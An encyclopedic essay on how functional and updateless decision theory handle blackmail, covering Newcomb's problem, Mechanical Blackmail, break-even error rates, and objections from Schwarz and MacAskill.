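# Blackmail in functional and updateless decision theory: when refusing to pay works and how it can be exploited

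## The decision theories and what makes a demand blackmail

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Blackmail is an awkward case for it because, once a threat has arrived, paying is often better for the target than refusing, yet a reputation for paying attracts threats. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory are two closely related theories developed on the online forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under both, an agent should refuse many threats even after they have been made, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal has nothing to gain by threatening. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the blackmailer's conduct depends on what the target would do, and much of the argument over these theories concerns cases where that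 dependence is weak or missing.

The four decision theories discussed here are all forms of expected utility theory. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest sum. The theories differ over what the agent should imagine changing when it considers a different choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it imagines changes only in the act and what the act causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value once the agent learns it has done it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats its choice as the output of a decision function, a fixed rule that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. It chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere that anyone runs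 or predicts the function. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy assigns a response to every situation the agent might face. For example, "pay" is an act, while "pay if the demand is under $100, otherwise refuse" is a policy.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor is a party that works out, by reasoning or simulation, what an agent would do and acts on the result. In this case, she put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only that box. She has been right 99% of the time, and she has already left. An agent following CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are settled and taking box A adds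 $1,000 either way. An agent following EDT takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

Gary Drescher's 2006 variant makes both boxes transparent. The predictor now fills box B only if she expects that the agent would leave box A even on seeing both boxes full. If they see the million, CDT and EDT agents now both take everything, getting $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The EDT agent already knows that box B is full, so leaving box A no longer provides evidence of it. FDT and UDT agents leave the $1,000 in box A.

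Leaving box A when box B is visibly full looks perverse. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) justify it by having the agent ask what follows if its decision function returns "leave box A" whenever it sees a full box. The predictor foresees this 99 times in 100, and the agent gets the million. Otherwise the agent finds box B empty and takes the $1,000, so the average is $990,010. If the function returns "take both", the agent usually finds box B empty and collects $1,001,000 only when the predictor makes one of its rare mistakes, so the average is $11,000. The agent uses the sight of the full box to identify its function's input, but does not treat the million as guaranteed. A UDT agent makes the same choice by comparing the two policies before it enters the room.

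Many philosophers think this is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz grants that most people who take both leave with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million, but thinks this is because the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is fair because the predictor rewards a predictable choice, whatever theory lies behind it.

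### Subjunctive dependence

The contested claim is that a prediction made yesterday varies with a choice made today, though nobody in this debate thinks a signal travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, and it would be odd to imagine the sum changing on one calculator but not the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between two events when both depend on the same computation. An accurate predictor in effect has a second calculator, which may be a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. If she sometimes errs, the link is weaker but still exists.

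Correlation alone does not make a prediction depend on an agent's decision function. Two calculators may both be pink, but repainting one would not change the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both, because the prediction would have been the same whatever its decision function returned. So a good track record does not by itself establish dependence. Yet the article treats the prediction as dependent on the agent's decision function when the predictor merely looks up the agent's movements in a reliable appointment book. The two cases differ, but the article gives no general test for telling them apart.

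FDT's proponents admit that an open problem underlies this. If a decision function returns "refuse" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would have happened had it returned "pay" is like asking how the world would look if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for working out which facts would change, and their equations take a diagram of the dependencies as given. Two people who draw the diagram differently can therefore both apply FDT correctly and disagree about whether to pay a blackmailer.

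### From Wei Dai's proposal to functional decision theory

Wei Dai (2009) made the earliest of these proposals in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of 13 August. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the word "updateless". Dai models the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sense data and returns a string as its decision. The agent considers the programs that might describe its world, finds every place where they call its code with that input, and returns the output that makes those programs run as it most prefers. Possibilities that its output cannot influence drop out of this comparison, but the agent never discards any in a separate step of updating on evidence.

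In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) identified two ideas while looking for a standard by which to judge the decision procedures of artificial agents, whose source code other parties might read. One is to choose policies instead of acts. The other is to imagine changing the algorithm's output wherever it runs, instead of changing one physical act. A theory can adopt the first idea without the second. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends one that chooses policies but keeps causal dependence. A prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs shows what the second idea adds. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. The programs have nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An agent that holds its twin's move fixed will defect even if it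 chooses policies, while one that recognizes that the same algorithm produces both moves will cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares named functional decision theory and emphasized the second idea, using diagrams adapted from causal modelling. Levinstein and Soares then presented it to philosophers with the slogan that an agent should intervene on its algorithm and not on its action. Dai agreed only in part. In the comments on riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), Dai preferred to condition on statements of the form "this source code outputs this policy", much as an EDT agent conditions on its act. Dai found this simpler and knew of no compelling argument for the causal-style alternative.

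One version of FDT chooses an act for the situation at hand, and another chooses a whole policy. Dai's 2009 theory chose acts, and Dai later found a problem it could not handle. Two copies of an agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and both win only if one answers A and the other B. An agent that considers only what to output on seeing 1 cannot settle what its copy will output on seeing 2, and riceissa reports that both copies answer A. An agent that chooses a policy picks "A on 1, B on 2" and wins. The equations in the 2017 paper are written for acts, although Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version and that none of their cases depends on the difference. The two versions agree when there is one possible demand and one answer to give, but they can differ when a target has to settle its answers to several possible demands together.

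### Telling a threat from a trade

Blackmail in everyday English usually means threatening to reveal a secret, but writers on these theories use the word for any kind of extortion. This raises the question of how extortion differs from ordinary business, since a shopkeeper also withholds goods from people who don't pay.

The obvious way to distinguish trade from blackmail is to compare each with a default, meaning what would have happened if the other party had made no proposal. Trade gives the target at least one option better than the default, while blackmail leaves only worse options, one of which benefits the blackmailer. But once the proposal has been made, the default is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should matter more than any other unavailable outcome, such as one in which a stranger gives the target $1,000. A decent reply is that the target's own policy could have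 brought about the default, since a blackmailer who expected a refusal might have stayed away, whereas no policy of the target's would make a stranger hand over the money.

Still, the default is hard to define. Defining it as doing nothing gives the wrong answer when a bystander asks $1,000 to pull out a drowning child. Most people would call that extortion, although doing nothing means letting her drown. The baseline there seems to be what the bystander ought to do, but people disagree about moral baselines. When firefighters strike, for example, the union and the city can each accuse the other of holding the public hostage. A default of non-interference also turns criminal law into blackmail, because a prison sentence is worse than being left alone. Appealing to effort works a little better, since planting a bomb is a burden and keeping one's bread is not, but it has trouble with the person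 who enjoys blowing up cars.

Another approach is to define blackmail by whether the target wants other people to make the same kind of offer or demand. Someone who buys bread wants bakers to keep selling it, but someone who pays a kidnapper does not want more kidnappers. A UDT agent reasons in much the same way. The definition is nearly circular, though, because "blackmail" then means little more than "a demand it is better to be known to refuse", which makes the advice to refuse blackmail empty.

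A more useful working definition of blackmail is a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would have no reason to arrange if it knew the target would not respond. This definition depends on the threatener's motives instead of a moral baseline.

In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers him a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can't enforce the debt, but she is very good at telling whether people mean to pay, and she would drive on if she knew he would not. This is a trade because she has arranged no harm in order to extract money, and a traveller disposed to pay loses $1,000 but survives. In a second case, a vandal demands $1,000 for not wrecking a car worth $20,000. Wrecking it would bring him no pleasure and some risk of arrest. This is blackmail because he would have no reason to go near the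 car if he knew the owner would never pay, so an owner disposed to refuse loses nothing.

An FDT agent pays the driver and refuses the vandal, while a CDT agent does the reverse. Once the CDT agent reaches the city, it already has its lift, so it keeps the money. Once the vandal has made his threat, and assuming he would carry it out, the CDT agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $20,000.

The definition has problems of its own. By this test, a vandal who hates the owner and would have wrecked the car anyway is offering a trade when he asks for $1,000 to hold off. An extortionist could make the same demand in the same words, so a target often cannot tell which kind it is facing. The test also gives a would-be extortionist a reason to make himself spiteful, so that his threats pass for offers. One can object that he would not have made himself spiteful if he had expected his targets to ignore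 him, but then the classification depends on when his motives are assessed. The phrase "a target known not to respond" is also too vague, since such a target still has to do something and the definition does not say what.

An agent following FDT or UDT doesn't strictly need to label a demand as blackmail. It compares its possible responses by considering how the other party would have behaved given each one, and this comparison already accounts for whatever is special about blackmail. With a flat rule against giving in to blackmail, someone still has to decide which demands count as blackmail, which is the hard part.

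Two narrower terms are still useful as working definitions, though their usage is not settled. Logical blackmail is a threat that someone makes or withholds depending on what they compute the target's decision function will output. For example, a blackmailer might read a trading program's source code and strike only if the code shows that it would pay. Soares and Fallenstein call a case of this sort the "Counterfactual Blackmail problem", but here counterfactual blackmail means a threat whose harm falls in a situation other than the one in which the target is asked to pay. For example, someone might demand $1,000 after a coin lands heads, saying that if it had landed tails, he would have wrecked the car of anyone he predicted would refuse. A CDT agent refuses because the coin has landed and the car is safe. A UDT agent chooses its policy as if the coin had not yet landed, so it has to consider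 the possible damage to the car.

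## Mechanical blackmail: why functional decision theory refuses

A vandal who threatens to wreck a car may lose his nerve, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail case, the threat is carried out automatically. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, sends the target a blackmail letter and publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and only the payment can stop it. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. Her predictions are always right. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

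The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if not, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure the target will pay. Her demand is blackmail in the sense used here because she would have no reason to start the program against someone she knew would ignore the letter.

The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who made the target an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has read the system's source code can release a virus that will crash the market, costing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each, unless the system wires $100 million within a day. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the size of the demand relative to the harm matters once the blackmailer can make mistakes.

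### Why CDT and EDT agents pay

A CDT agent takes the letter as given. The program is already running, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An EDT agent asks how it would expect to fare on learning that it had received the letter and refused, and the answer is again a loss of $1,000,000. But a perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who will refuse, so an EDT agent that fully trusts her predictions gives refusal a probability of zero. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use for EDT leaves out acts with zero probability, so this agent pays because paying is the only option it evaluates. If it allows even a tiny chance that she is wrong, it evaluates refusal too, but still pays because refusing looks worse. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows that CDT and EDT agents are safe to blackmail.

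Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, either agent would pay up to $1,000 for a binding promise to refuse, since the promise would deter her. Soares and Fallenstein similarly point out that someone who used CDT to design an agent for this situation would build one that refuses, yet a CDT agent already in the situation pays the blackmailer.

A CDT agent is drawn to make a promise only if making it can cause the blackmailer to predict something different. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher first copies the agent's original source code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it cannot pay, and the researcher decides afterwards whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and predicts from the copy whether the agent will take it, so an agent that would rewrite itself is safe.

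A CDT agent turns the chance down. It reasons that nothing it does now can affect the researcher's model of it, and that if the virus comes anyway, it will want to be free to pay. If it is sure that the model also declines the change, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from making it, because an agent that cannot pay loses $150 million to the virus instead of $100 million. So a CDT agent that can modify itself would not necessarily remove this weakness. Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't remove it either, if the agent judges policies only by what they cause. Such an agent refuses in the original virus case but pays in Retro Blackmail, where it can no longer causally affect the researcher's copy.

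### The formula and the two hypotheticals

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with an equation that, with part of it put into words, reads:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *x* is the agent's observation, in this case the letter. *P* gives the probability the agent assigns to each possibility. *G* is a diagram whose arrows show which facts depend on which, whether subjunctively or through ordinary cause and effect. The act *a* is one of the agent's options, here "pay" or "refuse". *V* is the value of the outcome to the agent, and E(*V* | …) is the probability-weighted average of that value, supposing whatever follows the bar. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, recalculates whatever the arrows lead to from there, and leaves everything else unchanged.

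The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears twice with different meanings. On the left, it is the act the agent ends up taking. Inside the brackets, it is an item in the agent's diagram that stands for that act before the agent knows what it will be. The definition is not circular, because the agent needs only a label for the result of its calculation, and a program can contain an accurate description of its own code.

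The CDT equation makes a useful comparison:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

Here "do" sets the physical act instead of the function's output. The CDT equation also conditions on "Obs = *x*", meaning that the agent's observation is *x*, so a CDT agent imagines only situations in which it has seen the letter. The FDT equation has no such condition.

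In an FDT agent's diagram of the mechanical blackmail, an arrow runs from "what my function returns on seeing a letter" to "whether the blackmailer starts the program", because the blackmailer decides by predicting that output. The agent refuses after comparing the results of each output. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, the letter arrives, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a letter would lose the agent $1,000,000, but the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never starts the program, so the agent loses nothing.

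UDT agents also refuse. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this by applying a proof-searching algorithm to a version of Retro Blackmail in which the agent cannot rewrite itself. The algorithm ranks the outcomes in millions of dollars: 0 for no blackmail, −100 for blackmail and payment, and −150 for blackmail and refusal. Starting with the best outcome, it searches for a proof that one of the policies leads there. It finds no such proof for paying, since the researcher would use the virus against an agent that pays. It does find one for refusing, because the researcher's model of the agent would also refuse and the virus would stay unused. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse". Nobody could run it as written, since it must determine whether a proof exists however long the search might take. It also depends on outcomes that the agent can prove, so it is poorly suited to a blackmailer who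 might make a mistake.

### What the letter changes

An FDT agent that refuses after receiving the letter still uses the letter as evidence, to work out which of its possible decisions it is making. Its diagram has one entry for what its function returns on seeing a letter and another for what it returns on seeing none. Since a letter has come, the agent is setting the first entry, the only one that affects the blackmailer's prediction. A CDT agent uses the letter to rule out every possibility in which no letter arrived, so it can only choose between two losses.

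When an FDT agent holding the letter imagines refusing, it therefore imagines a world in which there was probably no letter, without believing that it lives in that world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined worlds to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes from its beliefs and uses only to rank its options. They admit that a world without the letter is impossible once the letter has come, but say that a CDT agent also imagines an impossible world when it considers refusing, one in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. If the predictor is perfect, "the letter came" and "the target refuses" cannot both be true, so an FDT agent imagining refusal gives up the first assumption that the letter came, while a CDT agent keeps it and gives up the predictor's perfection.

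Soares and Fallenstein suggest a way to make the refusal seem less strange. To predict the target's response to the letter, the blackmailer has to work through the target's reasoning. That reasoning is the same whether the target has received a real letter or the blackmailer is only making her prediction, so in a sense the target acts as if it could not tell which is happening.

With a perfect predictor, an FDT agent never has to carry out its refusal, because the blackmailer sends no letter to an agent that would refuse to pay. This makes the original case a fairly easy test of the theory, since the agent loses nothing by being disposed to refuse.

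### Acting as if already committed

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need binding promises, because they already act as they would have promised to act. This would be an advantage, because a CDT agent can protect itself with a promise only if it anticipates the blackmailer and finds a way to bind itself before she makes her prediction. An FDT agent can respond to a kind of threat it has never considered as if it had prepared for it.

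A LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, presents the idea as a generalized form of precommitment. In its example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to release damaging information unless the target pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he would not have made it unless he predicted that the target would pay. Everyone agrees that a target who can bind itself beforehand to refuse should do so. The post proposes a single commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier.

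A CDT agent could accept much of that proposal, since a general commitment made today can influence predictions that people make tomorrow. FDT's advocates go further and think the target should refuse even if it never committed to anything and first considers the question after the letter arrives. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this step. They accept that a rational agent can have reason to bind itself today against something that will be rational for it to do tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory whose followers should replace it as soon as they can is a weak candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Their reply gives a reason to want a theory that its followers should keep, but it doesn't prove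 that the correct theory must have this property.

An FDT agent holding the letter also does not want to become a CDT agent just long enough to pay. A function that returned "switch to CDT and pay" would be a function that pays, and the blackmailer would have foreseen it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT conflicts with the view, common among economists, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A CDT agent would be safer if it could arrange never to open its post, since the blackmailer would know that it could not meet a demand it had not read. An FDT agent gains nothing from such an arrangement, because reading the letter would not make it pay.

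FDT agents do not always act as they would have promised to. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game much like a prisoner's dilemma in which one of two identical agents is a guard and the other an inmate. Each knows its role, so the role is part of the input *x*, and the diagram has separate entries for what the function returns as guard and as inmate. An agent that sets only the guard's entry treats the inmate's move as fixed, and defects. The inmate reasons the same way and defects too, although both would have promised beforehand to cooperate in either role. As with Dai's two numbered copies, an agent that chooses a whole policy avoids the problem. The problem doesn't arise in the mechanical blackmail because the target has only one letter to answer.

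### When the blackmailer can make mistakes

Real blackmailers misjudge people, and a target that refuses will then sometimes suffer the harm. Let *D* be the harm and *d* the demand. The error rate *e* is the probability that the blackmailer threatens a target who would refuse, and *q* is the probability that she threatens one who would pay. A payer receives a letter with probability *q* and then loses *d*, so its expected loss is *qd*. A refuser receives one with probability *e* and then loses *D*, so its expected loss is *eD*. Refusing is therefore better when

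*eD* < *qd*, or equivalently *e* < *q* × (*d*/*D*).

This compares always paying with always refusing and leaves out targets that refuse some of the time. The CDT agent's rule is a special case. Because the agent takes the letter as given, it in effect sets both *e* and *q* to 1, and so pays any demand smaller than the harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, which makes *q* equal to 1. With *D* at $1,000,000 and *d* at $1,000, the break-even error rate is 0.1%. In their example, the error rate is 0.09%, so a refuser expects to lose $900 and a payer $1,000, and an FDT agent refuses. They also write that the agent pays at an error rate of 0.011%, which contradicts their arithmetic because a refuser would expect to lose only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which a refuser would expect to lose $1,100.

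| Error rate | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's loss | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

FDT's advice in this case therefore depends on how accurate the blackmailer is, and a slightly less accurate blackmailer can get an FDT agent to pay.

Even when refusing is correct by this rule, a few refusers bear all the losses. Imagine 10,000 targets who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, all facing a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09%. Every payer gets a letter and loses $1,000, for a total of $10 million. About nine refusers get letters and lose $1 million each, for a total of $9 million. Refusers therefore lose $100 less on average. Any of the nine who knows it will refuse can tell from the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake.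 An FDT agent refuses even then, which critics such as Schwarz consider irrational.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that such losses are worth accepting for the sake of a good policy. In its example, an extortionist encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted a hack and attracted the police, so it attacks only companies it predicts will pay. The post treats the extortionist as another player in a game, and players in games often accept a loss in one situation to do better in others. This seems right, but the losses are easy to accept in the post's example because the extortionist errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. At an error rate of 0.09%, the mechanical blackmailer's mistakes cancel nine-tenths of what the target gains by refusing.

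The break-even rate also means that an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is accurate enough to make FDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the mechanical blackmailer were only that accurate, she would threaten 1% of refusers. Refusers would then lose $10,000 each on average, about ten times what payers lose, so an FDT agent would pay her. The break-even rate is so low because the demand is tiny compared with the harm. In the virus case the demand is two-thirds of the harm, so if the researcher threatens every agent that would pay, an FDT agent refuses as long as the researcher threatens fewer than two-thirds of those that would refuse.

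The value of *q* matters just as much. If the mechanical blackmailer overlooked half the people who would pay, paying would cost only $500 in expectation and the break-even error rate would fall to 0.05%. A refuser's protection depends on how much more often the blackmailer threatens payers than refusers, and her overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that difference.

However, a careless blackmailer may not stay in business for long. In the mechanical case, a refusal costs her as much as it costs the target. If payers and refusers are equally common among the people she considers, she starts losing money on average at an error rate of 0.1%, the same rate at which an FDT agent starts to pay. She can make more mistakes and still profit if most people pay, or if exposure would hurt her less than it would hurt her targets.

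Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to represent how much the agent values each outcome, so the break-even error rate for actual money may differ. Most people would find losing $1,000,000 more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. For someone who found it two thousand times as bad, the break-even rate would be 0.05%, and an FDT agent with those preferences would pay the blackmailer whose error rate is 0.09%.

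The agent also has to use the probabilities it would have assigned before the letter came. Suppose it was 99.95% confident that the blackmailer was a perfect predictor, and thought there was a 0.05% chance that she threatened everybody. Then *e* is 0.05% and *q* is 1, so with the original payoffs the agent refuses, even though a refuser who receives a letter can infer that she threatens everybody. If the agent had known that from the start, *e* and *q* would both have been 1, and it would have paid.

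## Blackmail that has already arrived: the one-dollar demand and the lethal threat

An FDT agent loses nothing by being disposed to refuse blackmail as long as no threat ever comes. In the main example in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the threat has already come. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and they can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well but not infallibly, so even a firm refuser may be blackmailed. The target is also certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter any later blackmailer.

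Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. FDT's case for refusing is that blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone, but he cannot see how this bears on someone who has already received the demand. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, so the target can only pay $1 or face ruin.

A blackmailer who has been paid once usually has reason to return, and she can demand more than $1 the next time. A target who pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm could therefore lose nearly everything, so a CDT agent that foresees this may refuse the first demand. Schwarz's case removes this ordinary reason for refusing because the blackmailer makes only one demand. The only reason left is her prediction, which she has already made.

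Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT scores a refusal by situations in which no demand arrives and so nobody refuses. He advises FDT's defenders to discuss what would happen if FDT's output were "refuse", rather than what would happen "if the agent refused". This is good advice and fits the FDT equation. It makes the theory clearer, but no more attractive to someone who has already received the blackmail letter.

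A commenter on Schwarz's post made the same complaint using a case in which nobody threatens anything. In the version Schwarz gave in reply, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she gave him $20 instead of $10 only because she had worked out on Monday that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her. If Fred's decision function outputs "give it back", he ends up with $11, and if it outputs "keep it", he ends up with $10. So an FDT agent hands over the $9, even though he already has the $20 and Alice can do nothing to him.

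The commenter chose small sums on purpose, suspecting that people leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem partly because a million dollars is a generous gift and taking more seems greedy. But Fred's position is much like that of the traveller whom the driver rescued from the desert, except that Fred's benefit is smaller and doesn't involve a rescue. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay his $1,000 has to explain why Fred may keep his $9.

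### The number missing from the one-dollar case

Schwarz writes that FDT tells the target not to pay, but that depends on the blackmailer's error rate, which he does not give. By the break-even rule, if she threatens everyone who would pay, an FDT agent refuses only when her error rate is below the demand divided by the harm. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the limit for a $1 demand is one in a million. Most people would call a blackmailer extremely reliable if she wrongly threatened only one refuser in 10,000, but refusers would still lose an average of $100 each against her. Payers would lose $1, so an FDT agent would pay.

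A commenter made this point to Schwarz in 2022, adding that FDT determines exactly how small a demand has to be before the agent pays it. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the $1, but replied that there could still be a fallible blackmailer reliable enough that an FDT agent would refuse. He is right, because at an error rate of one in ten million, a refuser's expected loss is 10 cents, which is less than the $1 demanded. The agent therefore refuses, and if the demand comes anyway, it accepts ruin to save a dollar.

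However, I doubt anyone has grounds to believe that a human blackmailer is this reliable. Her error rate includes every way a refuser might receive a demand. She might misread people, bear a grudge, or send everybody the same letter. A target who refuses must have thought, before the demand came, that the combined probability of these was below one in a million.

 

An FDT agent in anything like ordinary life would therefore pay the dollar, as Schwarz recommends, though for a different reason. This makes the example poor evidence that FDT's followers would behave recklessly over small demands. It doesn't refute his objection, however, because a theory can give the wrong answer about a case nobody will ever meet.

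### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent chooses Left, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from the choice.

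MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left and burns. An agent disposed to take Left even on seeing a bomb will almost certainly find Left empty and save $100. By the break-even rule, this policy is better for anyone who values their life at less than 100 trillion trillion dollars. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes puzzles of this kind as versions of the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer. The structure is the same, since the $100 is the demand, the bomb is the harm, and the predictor sets up the harm only for agents she expects to pay.

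MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter pointed out that this matters. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction depended only on how the agent responds to an empty box, so a UDT agent that sees a bomb takes Right. The two sides disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

MacAskill thinks taking Left breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, an agent that knows the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. An agent looking at the bomb doesn't need probabilities, because it knows that it will die if it takes Left and lose $100 if it takes Right.

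Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. In Bomb, that account includes the predictor, who almost never puts a bomb in front of agents who would take Left. Demski therefore scores each policy using the probabilities from before the agent saw anything, which makes taking Left the best policy.

MacAskill objects that this standard would require people to ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but found by tasting that they prefer hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does best even by the earlier probabilities. This answer works for the sandwiches, because nobody set out the food by predicting the choice, but not for Bomb, where using the evidence in the ordinary way and following the best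 policy lead to different boxes.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Most of FDT's critics accept that it is better to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail, but deny that this makes refusing rational once the demand has come. MacAskill compares the standard for winning at chess, which is checkmate, with the rules of thumb that good players follow, such as not bringing the queen out early. He argues that a theory of rational acts sets a standard, while advice about what sort of agent to be is a rule of thumb. CDT can supply both, because it can be used to evaluate the effects of dispositions as well as acts. In a blackmail case, it may imply that the best disposition is to refuse and the best act is to pay.

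A critic restated this view on LessWrong in 2026 with another example. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Waking up is worth far more than a leg, so it is good to be disposed to cut off the leg. But a person who has been awake for thirty years gains nothing by doing so, and the critic thinks it would be crazy. On this view, an FDT agent confuses the question of how one would like to be built with what to do now.

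The distinction between rational acts and rational dispositions is sound, but it implies that a target who has received a letter acts rationally by paying, even though the kind of person it is rational to be would refuse. MacAskill accepts this result and says that a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act. FDT's defenders think a theory of choice should not give the person choosing two conflicting answers.

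Defenders of FDT also argue that its agents end up better off, but they count everyone the blackmailer considers, while critics count only the people who hold a letter. Against the mechanical blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose an average of $100 less than payers across the whole group. Among people who hold a letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1 million.

Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on the first measure. He prefers to ask how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and on that measure selfish CDT agents generally do better. But his measure ignores how a problem came about, which is what FDT agents are trying to influence. Averaging over everyone counts the people whom no blackmailer approached, and the dispute is about whether those people matter to someone who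 already has a letter. Guaranteed Payoffs is similarly weak as an argument against FDT, because it already assumes that an agent who sees the bomb should consider only outcomes in which the bomb is there.

Schwarz says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Soares concedes much the same in an email exchange that MIRI published in 2017. He says that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to use anything else for problems that began in its past. He addresses people who have not yet settled on a theory, and hopes they will find CDT agents' losses in cases like Retro Blackmail harder to accept than FDT's strange advice. Someone who finds FDT's advice in Bomb harder to accept than those losses can use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

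### Whether the target may be only a prediction

The best-known reply to Schwarz came from a commenter called dxu in a LessWrong discussion, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. It challenges the assumption that the person considering the letter must be the real target. In dxu's first example, a powerful predictor works out whether you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess and gives you $500 if you would. No game takes place, but one could also tell the story from the point of view of the player in the imagined game, who suddenly finds Kasparov across the board and has no idea why.

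Dxu thinks every blackmail case can be described in the same two ways, with the letter's recipient either real or imagined by the blackmailer. To predict the target's response, the blackmailer has to imagine a target who has received the letter, so "you have received a letter" describes the imagined target as well as a real one. Someone who decides to pay is almost certainly real, because blackmailers do threaten people who pay. Someone who decides to refuse is probably the imagined target, whose refusal has kept the blackmailer from threatening the real person.

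Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understands dxu's point but sees no argument that it is relevant to rational choice.

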